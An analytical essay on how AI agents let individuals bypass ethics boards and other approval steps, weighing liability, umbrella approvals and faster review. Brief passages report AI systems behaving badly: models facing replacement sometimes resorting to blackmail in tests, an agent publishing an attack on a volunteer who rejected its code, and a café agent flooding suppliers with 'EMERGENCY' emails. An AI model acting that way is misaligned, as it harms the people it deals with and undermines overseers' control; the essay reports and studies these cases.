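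Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Andon employs the baristas and took out the lease, so the customer could at least pursue the company. Blame would be harder to assign if someone let an agent open a business through a company with no money and no human staff who knew what it had promised the authorities.

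Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days in November, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. Businesses like this are unlikely to spread quickly, but a human café owner could still give an agent just the applications, which were a small part of this agent's work.

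### When applications cost almost nothing to write

Willison objects that the police officers and suppliers who dealt with the café's agent never agreed to take part in an experiment. Somebody at the police had to read the invented sketch and explain what was wrong with it. The agent also sent suppliers repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to undo its mistakes, and PYMNTS reports that it placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours. It had no plan to overwhelm anyone, but people had to spend time reading messages that took almost no effort to write.

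Ethics boards could face the same imbalance. Suppose a board's reviewers have 1,000 hours a year and receive 200 applications, of which 10 are harmful. They spend five hours on each and catch 60 percent of the harmful ones. Agents then make applications so easy to write that the board receives 500, with the same proportion of harmful ones. The reviewers now have two hours for each, and catch 40 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

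| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200 | 500 |
| Time for each | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Harmful applications | 10 | 25 |
| Stopped | 6 | 10 |
| Approved | 4 | 15 |

The board stops more harmful studies than before and looks busier, but almost four times as many get through as before. If it instead kept spending five hours on each application, 300 would be waiting at the end of the first year and 600 at the end of the second, and more researchers would have a reason to skip review if they could.

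The extra applications would do some good if they came from people who used to skip review because they didn't know how to write a protocol. An agent can explain what a board requires and draft the documents in an afternoon, though an outsider must still find a board willing to review the study.

Research funders have already had trouble with the number of applications they receive. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, announced that some scientists were submitting very large numbers of grant applications, possibly written with AI. One had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The agency limited each lead scientist to six a year, though it said that few had submitted more than that. Grant review is not a safety check, but the number of applications left the agency's reviewers short of time, and ethics reviewers might face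 the same problem.

Wehr and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could also strain journal peer review, in which other scientists check a paper before publication, by quickly producing thousands of studies. Prystawski and colleagues share this concern and add that automation could leave fewer people trained to judge what the systems produce, so there would be fewer competent reviewers as the work grew. Neither team has measured these effects.

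Wehr and colleagues report that all the major scientific publishers currently require human authors or a substantial human contribution, so the team could not submit its system's fully automated papers for ordinary peer review. The rule depends largely on honesty, since people can put their own names on papers that agents wrote.

When agents make applications easy to prepare, it also becomes practical to apply to one board after another. Suppose each review board has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving a particular harmful study. If an agent adapts the application for ten boards and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 89 percent. Application fees would limit this. So would requiring applicants to disclose earlier rejections, if boards could check that they had done so.

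An application written by an agent may also be worse evidence of what will happen. An ethics form might ask what the researcher will do if a participant becomes distressed. A researcher who has to answer personally may realise that the study needs a counsellor, and find one. An agent can write "a trained counsellor will be available" in a second, and the researcher may submit that without hiring anybody, which leaves participants less safe even though the board sees a better answer.

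AI agents also make evidence easier to fabricate. The two boards that objected to GAO's fake trial asked for missing documents, and the investigators gave up. An applicant with an agent could produce plausible documents within minutes, so boards may soon be unable to rely on missing paperwork to detect a study that was never done. They would have to contact the laboratory that supposedly did the tests.

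Reviewers can respond by trusting polished applications less. The regulator in Carpenter and Ting's model treats an application that takes a lot of effort as a sign of quality. When applications take almost no effort, a careful regulator should stop inferring quality from apparent effort and examine the evidence more closely. That would reduce the number of approvals given without real review, but it takes more of the reviewers' time, which is already scarce because of the volume of applications.

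### Rosie's cancer vaccine

In medicine, someone using an AI agent still needs other people's laboratories. The best-known example is the case of Rosie, a dog in Sydney with mast cell cancer, a common skin cancer in dogs. Her owner, Paul Conyngham, works in AI and has no training in biology. After conventional treatment didn't get rid of the cancer, he asked ChatGPT what else might help. It suggested immunotherapy, which uses the body's defences against a tumour, and directed him to a genetics laboratory at the University of New South Wales.

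Conyngham paid the laboratory to sequence DNA from Rosie's tumour and healthy cells. He then used AI chatbots and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to look for mutations that a vaccine could teach her immune system to attack. The university's RNA Institute, under the chemist Pall Thordarson, made the vaccine. Rachel Allavena, a veterinary researcher at the University of Queensland, was responsible for giving it to Rosie, who had her first injection in December 2025.

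After the treatment, one large tumour shrank considerably, but another did not respond, and Rosie still had cancer. She had also received a checkpoint inhibitor, a drug that makes it easier for the immune system to attack tumours, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to the vaccine. Even without the second drug, one dog with no comparison group would be weak evidence. When news of the treatment spread around the world in March 2026, some people wrongly took it to mean that ChatGPT had cured a dog's cancer.

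AI's role is also easy to exaggerate. AI helped an owner with technical skills understand the science, choose targets and talk to experts, but university staff did the sequencing, made the vaccine and treated the dog.

The approval step was also a real check, even though AI helped with the paperwork. Specialists who knew how to treat dogs with cancer looked at the plan, and any of the three university teams could have refused to take part. Conyngham has said that getting ethics approval was harder than creating the vaccine, and that it took about three months of evening work on a document of roughly 100 pages.

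Rosie was dying, and Conyngham had more reason than anyone to weigh the risks to her carefully, so the three-month wait looks like the kind of harmful delay Pearce complains of. But an untested injection can cause pain or a fatal reaction, and a dog can't consent. The case doesn't settle how much of the wait was useful, but it shows that an outsider with AI can win the cooperation of gatekeepers who might otherwise have ignored a pet owner's email.

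### What laboratory work still requires

A controlled trial gives better evidence of how far AI can replace laboratory skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little experience attempt a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned some to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

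Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. So the result shows that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out that the models helped.

Models have improved a great deal since then. The models that Hong and colleagues tested date from about the same time as the AI Village agents, which left out their own experimental condition. A year later, Auto-Psych's agents ran series of experiments and found theories that predicted people's behaviour better than the leading ones in the literature. Better models would probably give a beginner in a laboratory better advice, so a repeat of the trial today might have a different result.

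But good advice doesn't provide equipment, materials or practical skill. Someone who wants to work with living cells must still get these from laboratories and suppliers, which can ask questions or refuse. An online experiment needs only a computer, some money and a way to reach strangers. Agents have therefore reduced people's practical dependence on others most in research where the likely harms are deception, distress and loss of privacy.

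## The argument that safety is lost, premise by premise

AI agents let some people act without approval, but it doesn't follow that anyone is less safe. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Some approval steps prevent serious harm.
2. They do so partly through practical dependence on people who insist on approval.
3. AI agents remove that dependence for a growing range of acts.
4. Nothing else replaces the lost protection as fast.

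If all four are true, harm rises, and the size of the rise depends on them together:

Extra harm = P × d × a × (1 − r)

Here P is the harm that approval steps now prevent, and d is the share of it that they prevent through practical dependence. The share of that dependence that agents remove is a, and the share of the lost protection that other safeguards replace is r. Suppose approval steps prevent 100 serious injuries a year, half of them through dependence. If agents remove 40 percent of the dependence and other safeguards replace a quarter of the lost protection, there are 15 more serious injuries a year. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the extra harm is zero if any one premise fails completely.

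The law article *Law-Following AI* makes a similar argument about would-be dictators, close to Anthropic's point about "many hands".

### Do approval steps prevent serious harm?

Nobody has run a study of ethics boards that would probably have detected a reduction in injuries if there were one. So although critics can point out that nobody has shown in fifty years that boards prevent injuries, this doesn't count against a benefit. Suitable evidence would be a study with, for example, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If that study found nothing, someone who had put the chance of a benefit at 50 percent would have reason to lower it to about 17 percent.

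The premise also requires only that "some" approval steps prevent serious harm, and midwives' licences and California's building code clearly do. However, an agent can't deliver a baby or nail down a roof, so these examples do little to show that agents endanger anyone. The argument works only if the approval steps that protect people are the same ones that agents weaken. The steps that agents weaken are mostly ethics reviews of online research, and there is little evidence that those reviews protect people. The two boards that turned down GAO's fake surgical trial give us a good reason to think that ethics review prevents some harm, but they were reviewing surgery rather than questionnaires.

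### Did people seek approval because they needed help?

Determined people have evaded review even when they needed a lot of help. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos whose DNA he had edited. The aim was to make the girls resistant to HIV, which their father carried.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of it all*, quote a provincial investigation which found that Dr He had recruited eight couples using forged ethics documents. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the team had healthy people take the blood tests in the couples' place. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, Dr He probably also hid what he was doing from many of the clinic's technicians and obstetricians. Neither twin got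 the intended genetic change, and the editing altered other parts of their DNA.

Dr He's practical dependence on other people made the project harder but did not stop it. The project needed embryologists, a clinic and a volunteer group that could introduce the team to couples. Dr He presumably forged an approval because someone was likely to ask for one.

Working with other people also creates witnesses, though they may keep quiet. Dr He told several scientists, mostly abroad, about the experiment, and none went public. Chen and colleagues think an earlier disclosure could have prevented the twins' birth, or at least the pregnancy that led to a third child, because the experiment ended as soon as the public heard of it. Someone who relies on agents has fewer human witnesses. *Law-Following AI* points out that an agent has no selfish reason to betray its user for a lighter sentence, and that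 the user may be able to erase its memory.

As far as anyone knows, Dr He's experiment is the only one of its kind. Evading approval may have been rare because it took so much forgery and so many people. But scientists also overwhelmingly opposed editing embryos for pregnancy, and few people had the skills. People who evade approval and don't announce their results may also go unnoticed.

Self-experimenters need much less help. *Self-censorship* (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) describes self-experimentation going back to before 1800. Barry Marshall swallowed the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* to show that it plays a part in stomach ulcers, and later won a Nobel Prize. One historical survey found eight scientists who died as a direct result of experimenting on themselves. Many of the early cases predate ethics boards, so we can learn little from them about why people seek approval.

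The recent cases are more useful. Pugh and colleagues report that self-experimentation outside accredited institutions is spreading, partly because consumers can now buy tools such as the gene editor CRISPR. In 2017 the biohacker Jo Zayner self-injected a home-made gene therapy meant to increase muscle growth. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of citizen scientists announced that they would make and take their own nasal vaccine. We would expect this pattern if needing help had been holding people back. But people may also feel freer to ignore a committee when they are risking only their own health, so the pattern may not extend to experiments on others.

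### How much dependence do agents remove?

Agents can't supply materials or facilities. Before Paul Conyngham had a vaccine made for his dog Rosie, he tried to get a drug from a manufacturer, which refused to supply it for a dog, according to POZ. The university that made the vaccine didn't inject it, so he had to take Rosie to Brisbane for the injection.

Agents can, however, hire people for physical tasks. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes RentAHuman, a start-up that lets agents book people to photograph a school building or post signs on a campus. A person hired for one errand may see too little of the plan to object to it, much like the technicians in Dr He's clinic. The agent's user still needs human help, but the helpers no longer provide much of a check.

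This has limits, because someone hired for an hour can't provide a sterile laboratory or a drug that only one company makes. Laboratory services are getting cheaper, though. Reason's *Man Successfully Designs mRNA Vaccine To Treat His Dog's Cancer* (2026) notes that Conyngham paid $3,000 for DNA sequencing and that a San Diego company plans to offer whole-genome sequencing for $100. Lower prices let more people try such projects, but a laboratory can still ask what the DNA is for.

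### Could liability replace approval?

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, sets out four conditions that determine whether liability works better than prior approval:

- Knowledge: whether the person acting or the authority understands the risk better.
- Ability to pay: whether the person who causes the harm could pay for all of it.
- Chance of a lawsuit: whether the victims could find that person and would sue.
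- Running costs: what each system costs to operate.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how the middle two conditions weaken people's incentive to be careful. Someone spends an amount x on precautions, which lowers the probability p(x) of causing harm h. The best choice for society minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

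A person with assets y, who would face a lawsuit with probability q, instead minimises:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

The last term, min(h, y), is the smaller of the harm and the person's assets, because nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose an experiment could do $1 million of harm, and the person running it has $50,000 and a 10 percent chance of facing a lawsuit. That person treats the harm as if it were $5,000. A precaution that reduces the chance of harm by 10 percentage points is worth $100,000 to society but only $500 to the person, so they won't take it if it costs $1,000.

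Prior approval doesn't have this problem, but in the model the regulator can't see each person's circumstances, so it sets one standard that is too strict for safe projects and too lax for dangerous ones. Shavell finds that using both systems is usually best, but liability adds nothing to regulation if people have too little money or are too unlikely to face a lawsuit.

The model assumes that nobody can act without meeting the regulator's standard, and agents undermine that assumption. A university that insists on ethics review can also be sued, because it has money and a known address. Someone working alone with an agent may have neither, and can avoid both the review and the lawsuit. Liability therefore tends to be weakest for the same people who can now act without review.

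It can be hard even to find out who is responsible for an agent. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the physician Adam Schiavi describes an agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its computer code. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh but stayed anonymous. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that fines and prison may not deter a system that doesn't value money or freedom, so punishing the agent would achieve little.

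People usually know their own plans better than a regulator does, which favours liability. But a beginner who relies on an agent may not understand the danger. In an extension of the model, Shavell shows that people who underestimate a risk take even less care under liability, and that a regulator with better information can correct this.

Liability is cheaper to run than review when harm is rare. Reviewing 1,000 surveys at $3,000 each costs $3 million. If nobody reviewed them and two led to lawsuits costing $100,000 each, the legal costs would be $200,000.

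Even if courts make no mistakes, victims may bear some of the harm. Under the usual test for negligence, a person is at fault for skipping a precaution only if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that this leads to too much risky activity, because people don't pay for risks that the courts consider reasonable. Suppose a $1,000 precaution would prevent $800 of expected harm to others. Skipping it is not negligent, and the others bear the $800. If agents make the activity so easy that 5,000 people take it up without the precaution, those people together impose $4 million of expected harm and owe nothing for it.

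Courts make mistakes, and *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that the resulting uncertainty discourages useful activity. It suggests that meeting a safety standard set in advance should reduce a firm's liability, or sometimes remove it. Approval can then encourage people to act, because they no longer have to guess what a court will decide.

Criminal law can deter people who couldn't pay damages. *Human genome editing* reports that a Shenzhen court convicted Dr He and two embryologists, fining Dr He 3 million yuan and sentencing him to three years in prison. Chen and colleagues put his wealth at several billion yuan, so prison was probably the more serious punishment. But the verdict came 13 months after Dr He announced the experiment on YouTube, even though the announcement made him easy to find. China had no explicit, binding rules on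 altering the human genome at the time of the experiment, and drafted new regulations only after the scandal.

Agents might provide a faster check than approval steps by refusing to help. *Law-Following AI* proposes that developers design agents to obey the law even when their users don't want them to. This could stop fraud, but many unreviewed experiments are legal, so an agent designed only to obey the law would help with them. Agents also may not follow the law reliably. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites tests of 16 models in simulated companies. When the models' goals conflicted with the company's or they faced replacement, every major model tested sometimes did something harmful, such as blackmail. The tests deliberately put the models in difficult situations, so they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

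Liability, criminal law and refusals by agents will replace some of the lost protection. They could replace most of it when an established company runs the experiment, but are much less likely to when the person acting is anonymous or has little money.

### When avoiding review is a gain

Even if harm rises when people avoid an approval step, society may be better off, because the step may have been blocking more good than harm. Reason takes this view of Rosie's treatment, asking why "bioethical bureaucrats" were involved at all in a vaccine that would affect only one dog.

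Whether avoiding review is a gain depends partly on who avoids it. The board in the invented example with 1,000 proposals caught 12 of the 20 harmful ones and obstructed 49 of the 980 harmless ones. If 1,000 similar projects now skip review, and we count every obstructed project as lost, 49 more harmless projects and 12 more harmful ones go ahead. That is a net gain unless a harmful project does more than about four times as much damage as a harmless one does good.

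But people with dangerous plans have more reason to avoid a board. If 100 of the 1,000 projects are harmful, the same board would have stopped 60 of them and obstructed 45 of the harmless ones. Skipping review is then a net loss even if the average harmful project does only as much damage as a harmless one does good. People may also skip review because they don't know how to apply, and then their projects may be no worse than anyone else's. Nobody has compared the projects that skip review with those that go through it.

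### Four acts without approval

The case for review is much stronger when the person acting puts others at risk. People who risk only themselves have a reason to weigh the danger against the benefit. Someone who experiments on others may get all the benefit while the others, who have had no chance to refuse, bear the danger.

| Act | Who bears most of the risk | Would anyone sue? | Could damages repair the harm? |
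|---|---|---|---|
| A dying patient treats themself | The patient | Probably not, since the patient caused the harm | No |
| An owner treats a pet | The animal | Probably not, since the owner caused the harm | No |
| Someone secretly tests persuasion on a forum | Thousands of users | Unlikely, since most would never know | Mostly, if anyone paid |
| Someone releases an engineered organism | Anyone it reaches | Only if investigators could trace it | Probably not |

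In 2020 the virologist Beata Halassy had a recurrence of breast cancer. She injected the tumour with viruses prepared in her own laboratory, while her oncologist monitored her. The tumour shrank, surgeons removed it, and she had been in remission for 45 months when the case report came out. An ethics board stated that the report needed no review because she had experimented on herself.

A patient who skips review loses the judgement of someone who is not desperate for a cure. Pugh and colleagues doubt that desperation alone prevents people from making their own choices. They cite John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and conclude that self-experiments do not always need a review board's approval beforehand.

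This is persuasive for Halassy, who understood viruses and had a doctor watching for problems. But a patient who relies on an agent's mistaken advice has not really agreed to the danger. They need someone to check the facts, though not necessarily someone with the power to refuse. Other people are also affected if the treatment uses a virus that could spread, or if the patient publishes the results and others copy them.

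**The pet.** Reason argues that Conyngham was competent to give any consent needed on Rosie's behalf. Most owners would represent a sick animal's interests well, since they want it to recover and will see it suffer if the treatment goes wrong. But an owner who hopes to sell the treatment might continue it for too long, and the animal can't object. Without review, the animal loses an independent representative and a check on whether the person treating it is competent. That loss is real, but a short examination by a vet with no stake in the treatment could prevent much of it, so it is hard to see why a dying dog's owner should need three months and a 100-page application.

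In the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, the committee couldn't insist on changes, so nobody with any authority represented the forum's users, made the messages less deceptive or could stop the experiment. The AI model couldn't fill that role, because its instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, as iAfrica reports. The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

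The experiment may have had some benefit. According to iAfrica, a draft of the findings reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers argued that knowing this would help platforms defend against manipulation, but that doesn't explain why strangers should bear the risk without knowing it.

After the researchers revealed what they had done, Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Someone working alone, with no plan to publish, would have no reason to tell the forum, and Reddit would have no university to complain to.

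Suppose such a person manipulates 5,000 users and does $20 of harm to each. The total is $100,000, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. The users could sue together, but first one of them would have to discover the experiment. So the person would probably never have to pay, even though money could make up for most of the harm.

Someone who releases an engineered insect or microbe without approval removes almost every protection that approval provides. Nobody can refuse the release, ask for a safer design or make them wait for better evidence. The power to stop an experiment is of little use once the organism is reproducing in the wild. The unilateralist's curse also applies, because one overconfident person can release the organism even if everyone else thinks it is too dangerous.

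Liability works poorly here. If the release does $10 billion of damage and the person responsible has $1 million, the victims can recover at most 0.01 percent of their losses. Shavell notes that environmental harm can be hard to trace to its source, so victims may recover nothing. Money also could not undo any deaths or extinctions the organism caused.

This is also the act where agents have done the least to remove people's dependence on others. But even a small loss of protection could matter a lot. If agents raised the chance of that $10 billion release by 1 in 10,000, they would add $1 million in expected harm, ten times the harm done to the forum's users.

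## Making review fast and cheap enough to keep

People who can act without approval will tend to ask for it only when asking is less trouble than going ahead without it. AI agents make going ahead easier, so a two-month wait is now a stronger reason not to apply.

### Does slow review make people avoid it?

The claim can be written as a condition. A person has a reason to apply if:

c < D + qL

Here c is what review costs them in fees and delay, D is the value of the help they would lose without approval, q is the chance of a penalty, and L is the size of that penalty. Suppose review would cost the owner of the supplement shop $2,000 and skipping it carries no penalty. If going without approval means losing $4,000 worth of help, the owner applies. If an agent reduces that loss to $500, the owner applies only if review costs less than $500.

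There is little evidence that more people skip review as it gets slower, and no study seems to have counted them. American companies attempted more mergers between competitors once small deals no longer needed advance notice, but that shows the effect of ending scrutiny rather than slowing it. At San Diego, researchers withdrew more applications as the queue grew, but presumably most of them dropped their studies rather than running them without approval.

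Some people seek review even when the law doesn't require it. Grohmann (2025), in *EthicAlly*, explains that Austrian law regulates ethics review of biomedical research but not of social science. When the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, a publicly funded research organisation, opened its committee to outside researchers who had no other committee to turn to, it soon had to consider how to handle all the interest. But journals and funders often ask social scientists for proof of review, and nobody asks the shop owner for it.

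Faster review will also bring back some people more than others. It will appeal to people with harmless plans, who mainly dislike the wait, but not to people who know their plans are dangerous, because they expect a refusal however fast the review is. But many dangerous plans come from people who believe their plans are safe. They don't expect a refusal, so a short wait might persuade them to apply.

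### Sorting by risk

The simplest way to speed up review is to spend less time on studies that can hardly hurt anyone. American rules already allow this through exemptions and expedited review, and HHS may widen the exemptions. International standards also allow it. *A World Health Organization tool for assessing research ethics oversight systems* (Coleman, Khadem and colleagues, 2025) presents 48 indicators for judging a country's system. A country can fully meet the indicator on mandatory review while exempting specified kinds of low-risk research.

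Boards don't always use the freedom they have. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* reports that the committee of a tropical medicine faculty in Thailand exempted no study in 45 months. Researchers whose studies needed a full meeting waited about 30 days for a first response. Boards also sort the same study differently. Patel and colleagues found that when 14 American hospitals received the plan for nurses to note problems on pocket cards, 12 boards used expedited review and two held a full meeting.

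Sorting applications by risk can improve safety if reviewers spend the saved time on riskier studies. The invented board has 1,000 hours a year to review 500 applications, 25 of them for harmful studies. If it spends two hours on each application, it catches 40 percent of the harmful studies, or 10. It could instead spend 12 minutes sorting each application, exempt 300, and spend four and a half hours on each of the other 200. If the catch rate rises steadily from 40 percent at two hours to 60 percent at five, the board would catch about 57 percent of the harmful studies it reviews. It would then stop more than 10 as long as it wrongly exempted no more than seven of the 25.

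To stay below seven, the board needs to sort submissions using questions with checkable answers. Answering "Is the risk minimal?" takes judgement, and an agent could learn which description of a study gets it exempted. Slides by UC San Diego (2024) on expedited review list features that may make a submission take longer, including research in schools, child patients, deception, and participants who don't speak English. A reviewer can usually check for these in minutes. The university expects about 20 percent of submissions to need the extra time.

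When a study is exempt from review, no disinterested person checks its plan. A board can still keep a record by requiring researchers to register the study under their own names, and it can keep some deterrence by auditing a few registered studies at random. These measures don't cover people outside institutions.

### One board for many sites

Cutting duplicate reviews of the same study could also save time. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* (McCausland, Haigh and colleagues, 2024) describes an Irish study of ageing among people with intellectual disabilities. The university's committee approved the study's fourth round of data collection in two months. The team then had to approach 48 more boards, which acted for the organisations that support the participants. Most agreed within 13 weeks, but six took 21 to 47 weeks, which delayed data collection by up to 11 months. The extra reviews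 did not change the study's protocol.

A second look might have been worthwhile for these participants, since some could not give consent themselves. But the organisations already knew the study from three earlier rounds, and boards seeing a new study might have found more to correct.

Replacing local boards with a single one gives up less protection than it seems to, because a local board can usually block a study only at its own hospital. Suppose ten hospitals receive a harmful plan and each board has a 60 percent chance of rejecting it. On average, four hospitals go ahead. If one equally good board decides for all ten, there is a 40 percent chance that all of them go ahead, so the average is still four. The single board can then spend some of the saved hours on a more thorough review.

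The change has drawbacks. A mistake now affects every hospital at once, and no local board can alert the others by objecting. The central board may not know that a particular surgeon is careless. A company that can choose its board may choose a lenient one.

In the United States, the revised Common Rule requires a single review board for most federally funded studies at several sites, with mixed results. Each hospital first signs a reliance agreement, which hands its review to another board. The National Institutes of Health paid for a standard agreement, SMART IRB, which many institutions adopted.

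Pearce cites several studies that did not find the hoped-for savings. One concluded that the policy had often "shifted or even increased burden rather than reduced it". Another, from 2023, still found duplicate local reviews and delays in starting studies. Hospitals no longer decided whether a study was ethical, but they still had to sign agreements and check local requirements.

Pearce is arguing a case, and some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. One cited paper, on the concerns of board members and staff, came out in 2018, before the Common Rule's requirement took effect. Early complaints may also reflect the difficulty of learning a new system. In the European brain injury study, hospitals waited about half as long where one central approval was enough, which suggests that the idea can work. The FDA's 2026 proposal would extend central approval to privately funded drug trials,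 but this will save much less time if every hospital repeats the old checks under another name.

### Settling questions at the meeting

Much of a review is waiting for letters. The board sends questions, the researcher answers a week later, and the board looks at the answers when it next meets. The Medical College of Wisconsin tried to fit this exchange into one meeting. Under its "Real-Time IRB", the researcher and the study coordinator attend the meeting. If the board can't approve the study, the two of them correct the application while the board moves on to other business, and then present it again.

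As Pearce reports it, the study by Spellecy and colleagues (2018) found that a real-time institutional review board (IRB) process cut turnaround from 63 days to 18.8, or by 70 percent. Pearce calls this perhaps the strongest evidence that boards cause delay and that the delay is curable. Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%* gives the starting figure as 70.6 days. The total time from submission to final approval fell by 40 percent.

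Even 40 percent would be a large saving, but the meetings may not account for all of it. According to the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Real-time IRB Experiment*, two of the college's four committees took part, and researchers nominated themselves. Researchers qualified only if at least three of their protocols in the past two years had been approved at the first meeting, with or without changes. People with that record would probably have had short reviews anyway. The college also aimed to give them a meeting within 14 to 20 days, so part of the saving may have come from moving up the queue.

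All the Medical College of Wisconsin's committees now use the scheme, but other departments must finish their own reviews first. To compare the new and old procedures fairly, the college could randomly assign willing researchers to one or the other and start timing both at the same point.

The board can still refuse or improve a study under the new format. At one meeting, a pharmacist noticed that a team planned to disguise an infusion by covering the bag, although the drug came in a bottle. Everyone agreed on a solution before the meeting ended. However, board members have less time to reconsider, and they may find it harder to refuse a colleague in person. Spellecy told Relias Media that the method does not solve every problem.

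Simpler changes can also save time. *IRB Reduces Student Study Review Time from 65 Days to 8 Days* (Young, 2021) describes how Northcentral University, an online institution in California, streamlined its process, though the data are unpublished. A survey of 43 sites cited by Caligiuri and colleagues linked faster approval to experienced staff and a high volume of applications. At Columbia University, staff answer researchers' questions before they submit. They held 501 consultations in two and a half years, according to *A personalized Institutional Review Board Liaison Service* (Abedin, Teller and colleagues, 2020).

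### AI help for applicants and reviewers

EthicAlly, which Grohmann built, gives similar advice to social scientists who have nobody to ask. The researcher selects a field and a country and pastes in the study plan. EthicAlly sends the plan to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, and returns a report in 30 to 60 seconds. The report covers requirements for every study, such as informed consent and confidentiality, and issues that matter only for some, such as how to interview people who have been through trauma. It also rates the ethical risk from 1 to 5 and suggests changes.

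This leaves every decision with the committee, as Grohmann, who heads one, wants. In 2024, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed going further. As Grohmann describes it, an institution would train a model on its committee's past decisions and let it look up the institution's policies when assessing a new plan. The model could help reviewers or take over part of their work.

Grohmann has several objections. A model can produce confident falsehoods, and it may give different verdicts on the same plan. If a participant is hurt, it may be unclear who is responsible. A model trained on the decisions of a committee that distrusts interviews will reproduce that bias. Committee members may also think less carefully if they believe the software has already done the work. Human reviewers have some of these faults too, including disagreeing with one another, so the two kinds of reviewer should be compared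 by how often each misses something important.

That needs a careful test. Grohmann mentions small trials from 2024 in which commercial models noticed basic ethical problems, but found little research on whether the objections above are correct. A model, like a board, could be tested with applications that contain planted flaws. This would be better than measuring how often it agrees with a committee. England's committees approved 94 percent of drug trials in one year, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with them just as often.

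Even an accurate model could be of little use to a reviewer if the applicant has the same one. Suppose a draft contains ten flaws and the applicant uses the model to find and fix seven. A reviewer who then uses the same model finds none of the remaining three and may be reassured by the clean result. A reviewer who also catches 70 percent of flaws, but whose errors are independent of the model's, would find about two of the three.

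If the applicant fixed the problems, the participants are still better off than if nobody had used the model. But an applicant can also have an agent reword the plan until the warnings disappear, without changing the study. Reviewers could use a different model, though models from different companies may share weaknesses. Checking facts outside the application would help more, for example by calling the counsellor promised in the plan. An AI system could help with these checks too, by searching the public database that would have exposed the false claim about GAO's fake device.

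### One approval for a family of agent-run studies

Agents can design a new experiment in minutes, which makes a separate review of each one impractical. Suppose an agent runs nine experiments in a row, basing each on the results of the last. If every experiment needed its own 28-day review, the reviews would add 252 days. An umbrella approval, which covers a defined family of studies, would require a single 28-day review for the whole series.

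Stanford's single approval for Auto-Psych worked this way, and it was safe because the agents could change so little. A board that wanted to offer such approvals more widely would have to decide what an agent may vary. For online questionnaires, the limits might look like this:

| The agent may vary | A person must ask the board before changing |
|---|---|
| The order and number of questions, up to a maximum | The consent form and the payment |
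| Which questions it picks from an approved list | The list |
| The number of participants, up to a maximum | Who may take part |
| How it analyses the answers | What personal data it collects |

The board should then review the worst study that these limits allow. One question about a dead parent may be harmless, while 40 in a row could be very distressing. If the board wouldn't approve 40 questions, it should set a lower maximum.

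Software that the agent can't alter should enforce the limits, because agents don't always follow instructions. Spot checks are a weak substitute. If an umbrella approval covers 200 experiments and two are harmful, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has only a 19 percent chance of seeing a harmful one.

Under an umbrella approval, the board can still refuse the whole family of studies, and a named person is still responsible for what the agent does. But there is no longer a pause between studies, when someone might have noticed that the research was drifting. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, has warned of a similar "scope creep" in medical AI. She fears that once people have accepted a system, its maker can change it considerably with less scrutiny than it had at the start, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

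### Utah's staged approvals

Utah is trying to reduce review in a different way, by checking everything at first and less as evidence builds up. The approval step is a doctor's decision to prescribe a medicine. In October 2026 the state let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after they are made, and then they check only a weekly sample.

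Each reduction gives up some protection. A doctor who must approve every prescription can stop a bad one. A review afterwards may come too late to prevent harm, but someone can still call the patient and correct the mistake. The weekly sample mostly protects future patients. Sampling is reasonable for an acne cream, since most errors would be mild and reversible, but not for anything that can kill on the first use.

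Reviewing a small number of patient cases can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If reviewers find no harmful error in n cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n.

| Cases reviewed without a harmful error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

Sampling is also slow. If one prescription in 100 is harmful and doctors check 20 a week, they would need 15 weeks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one harmful one.

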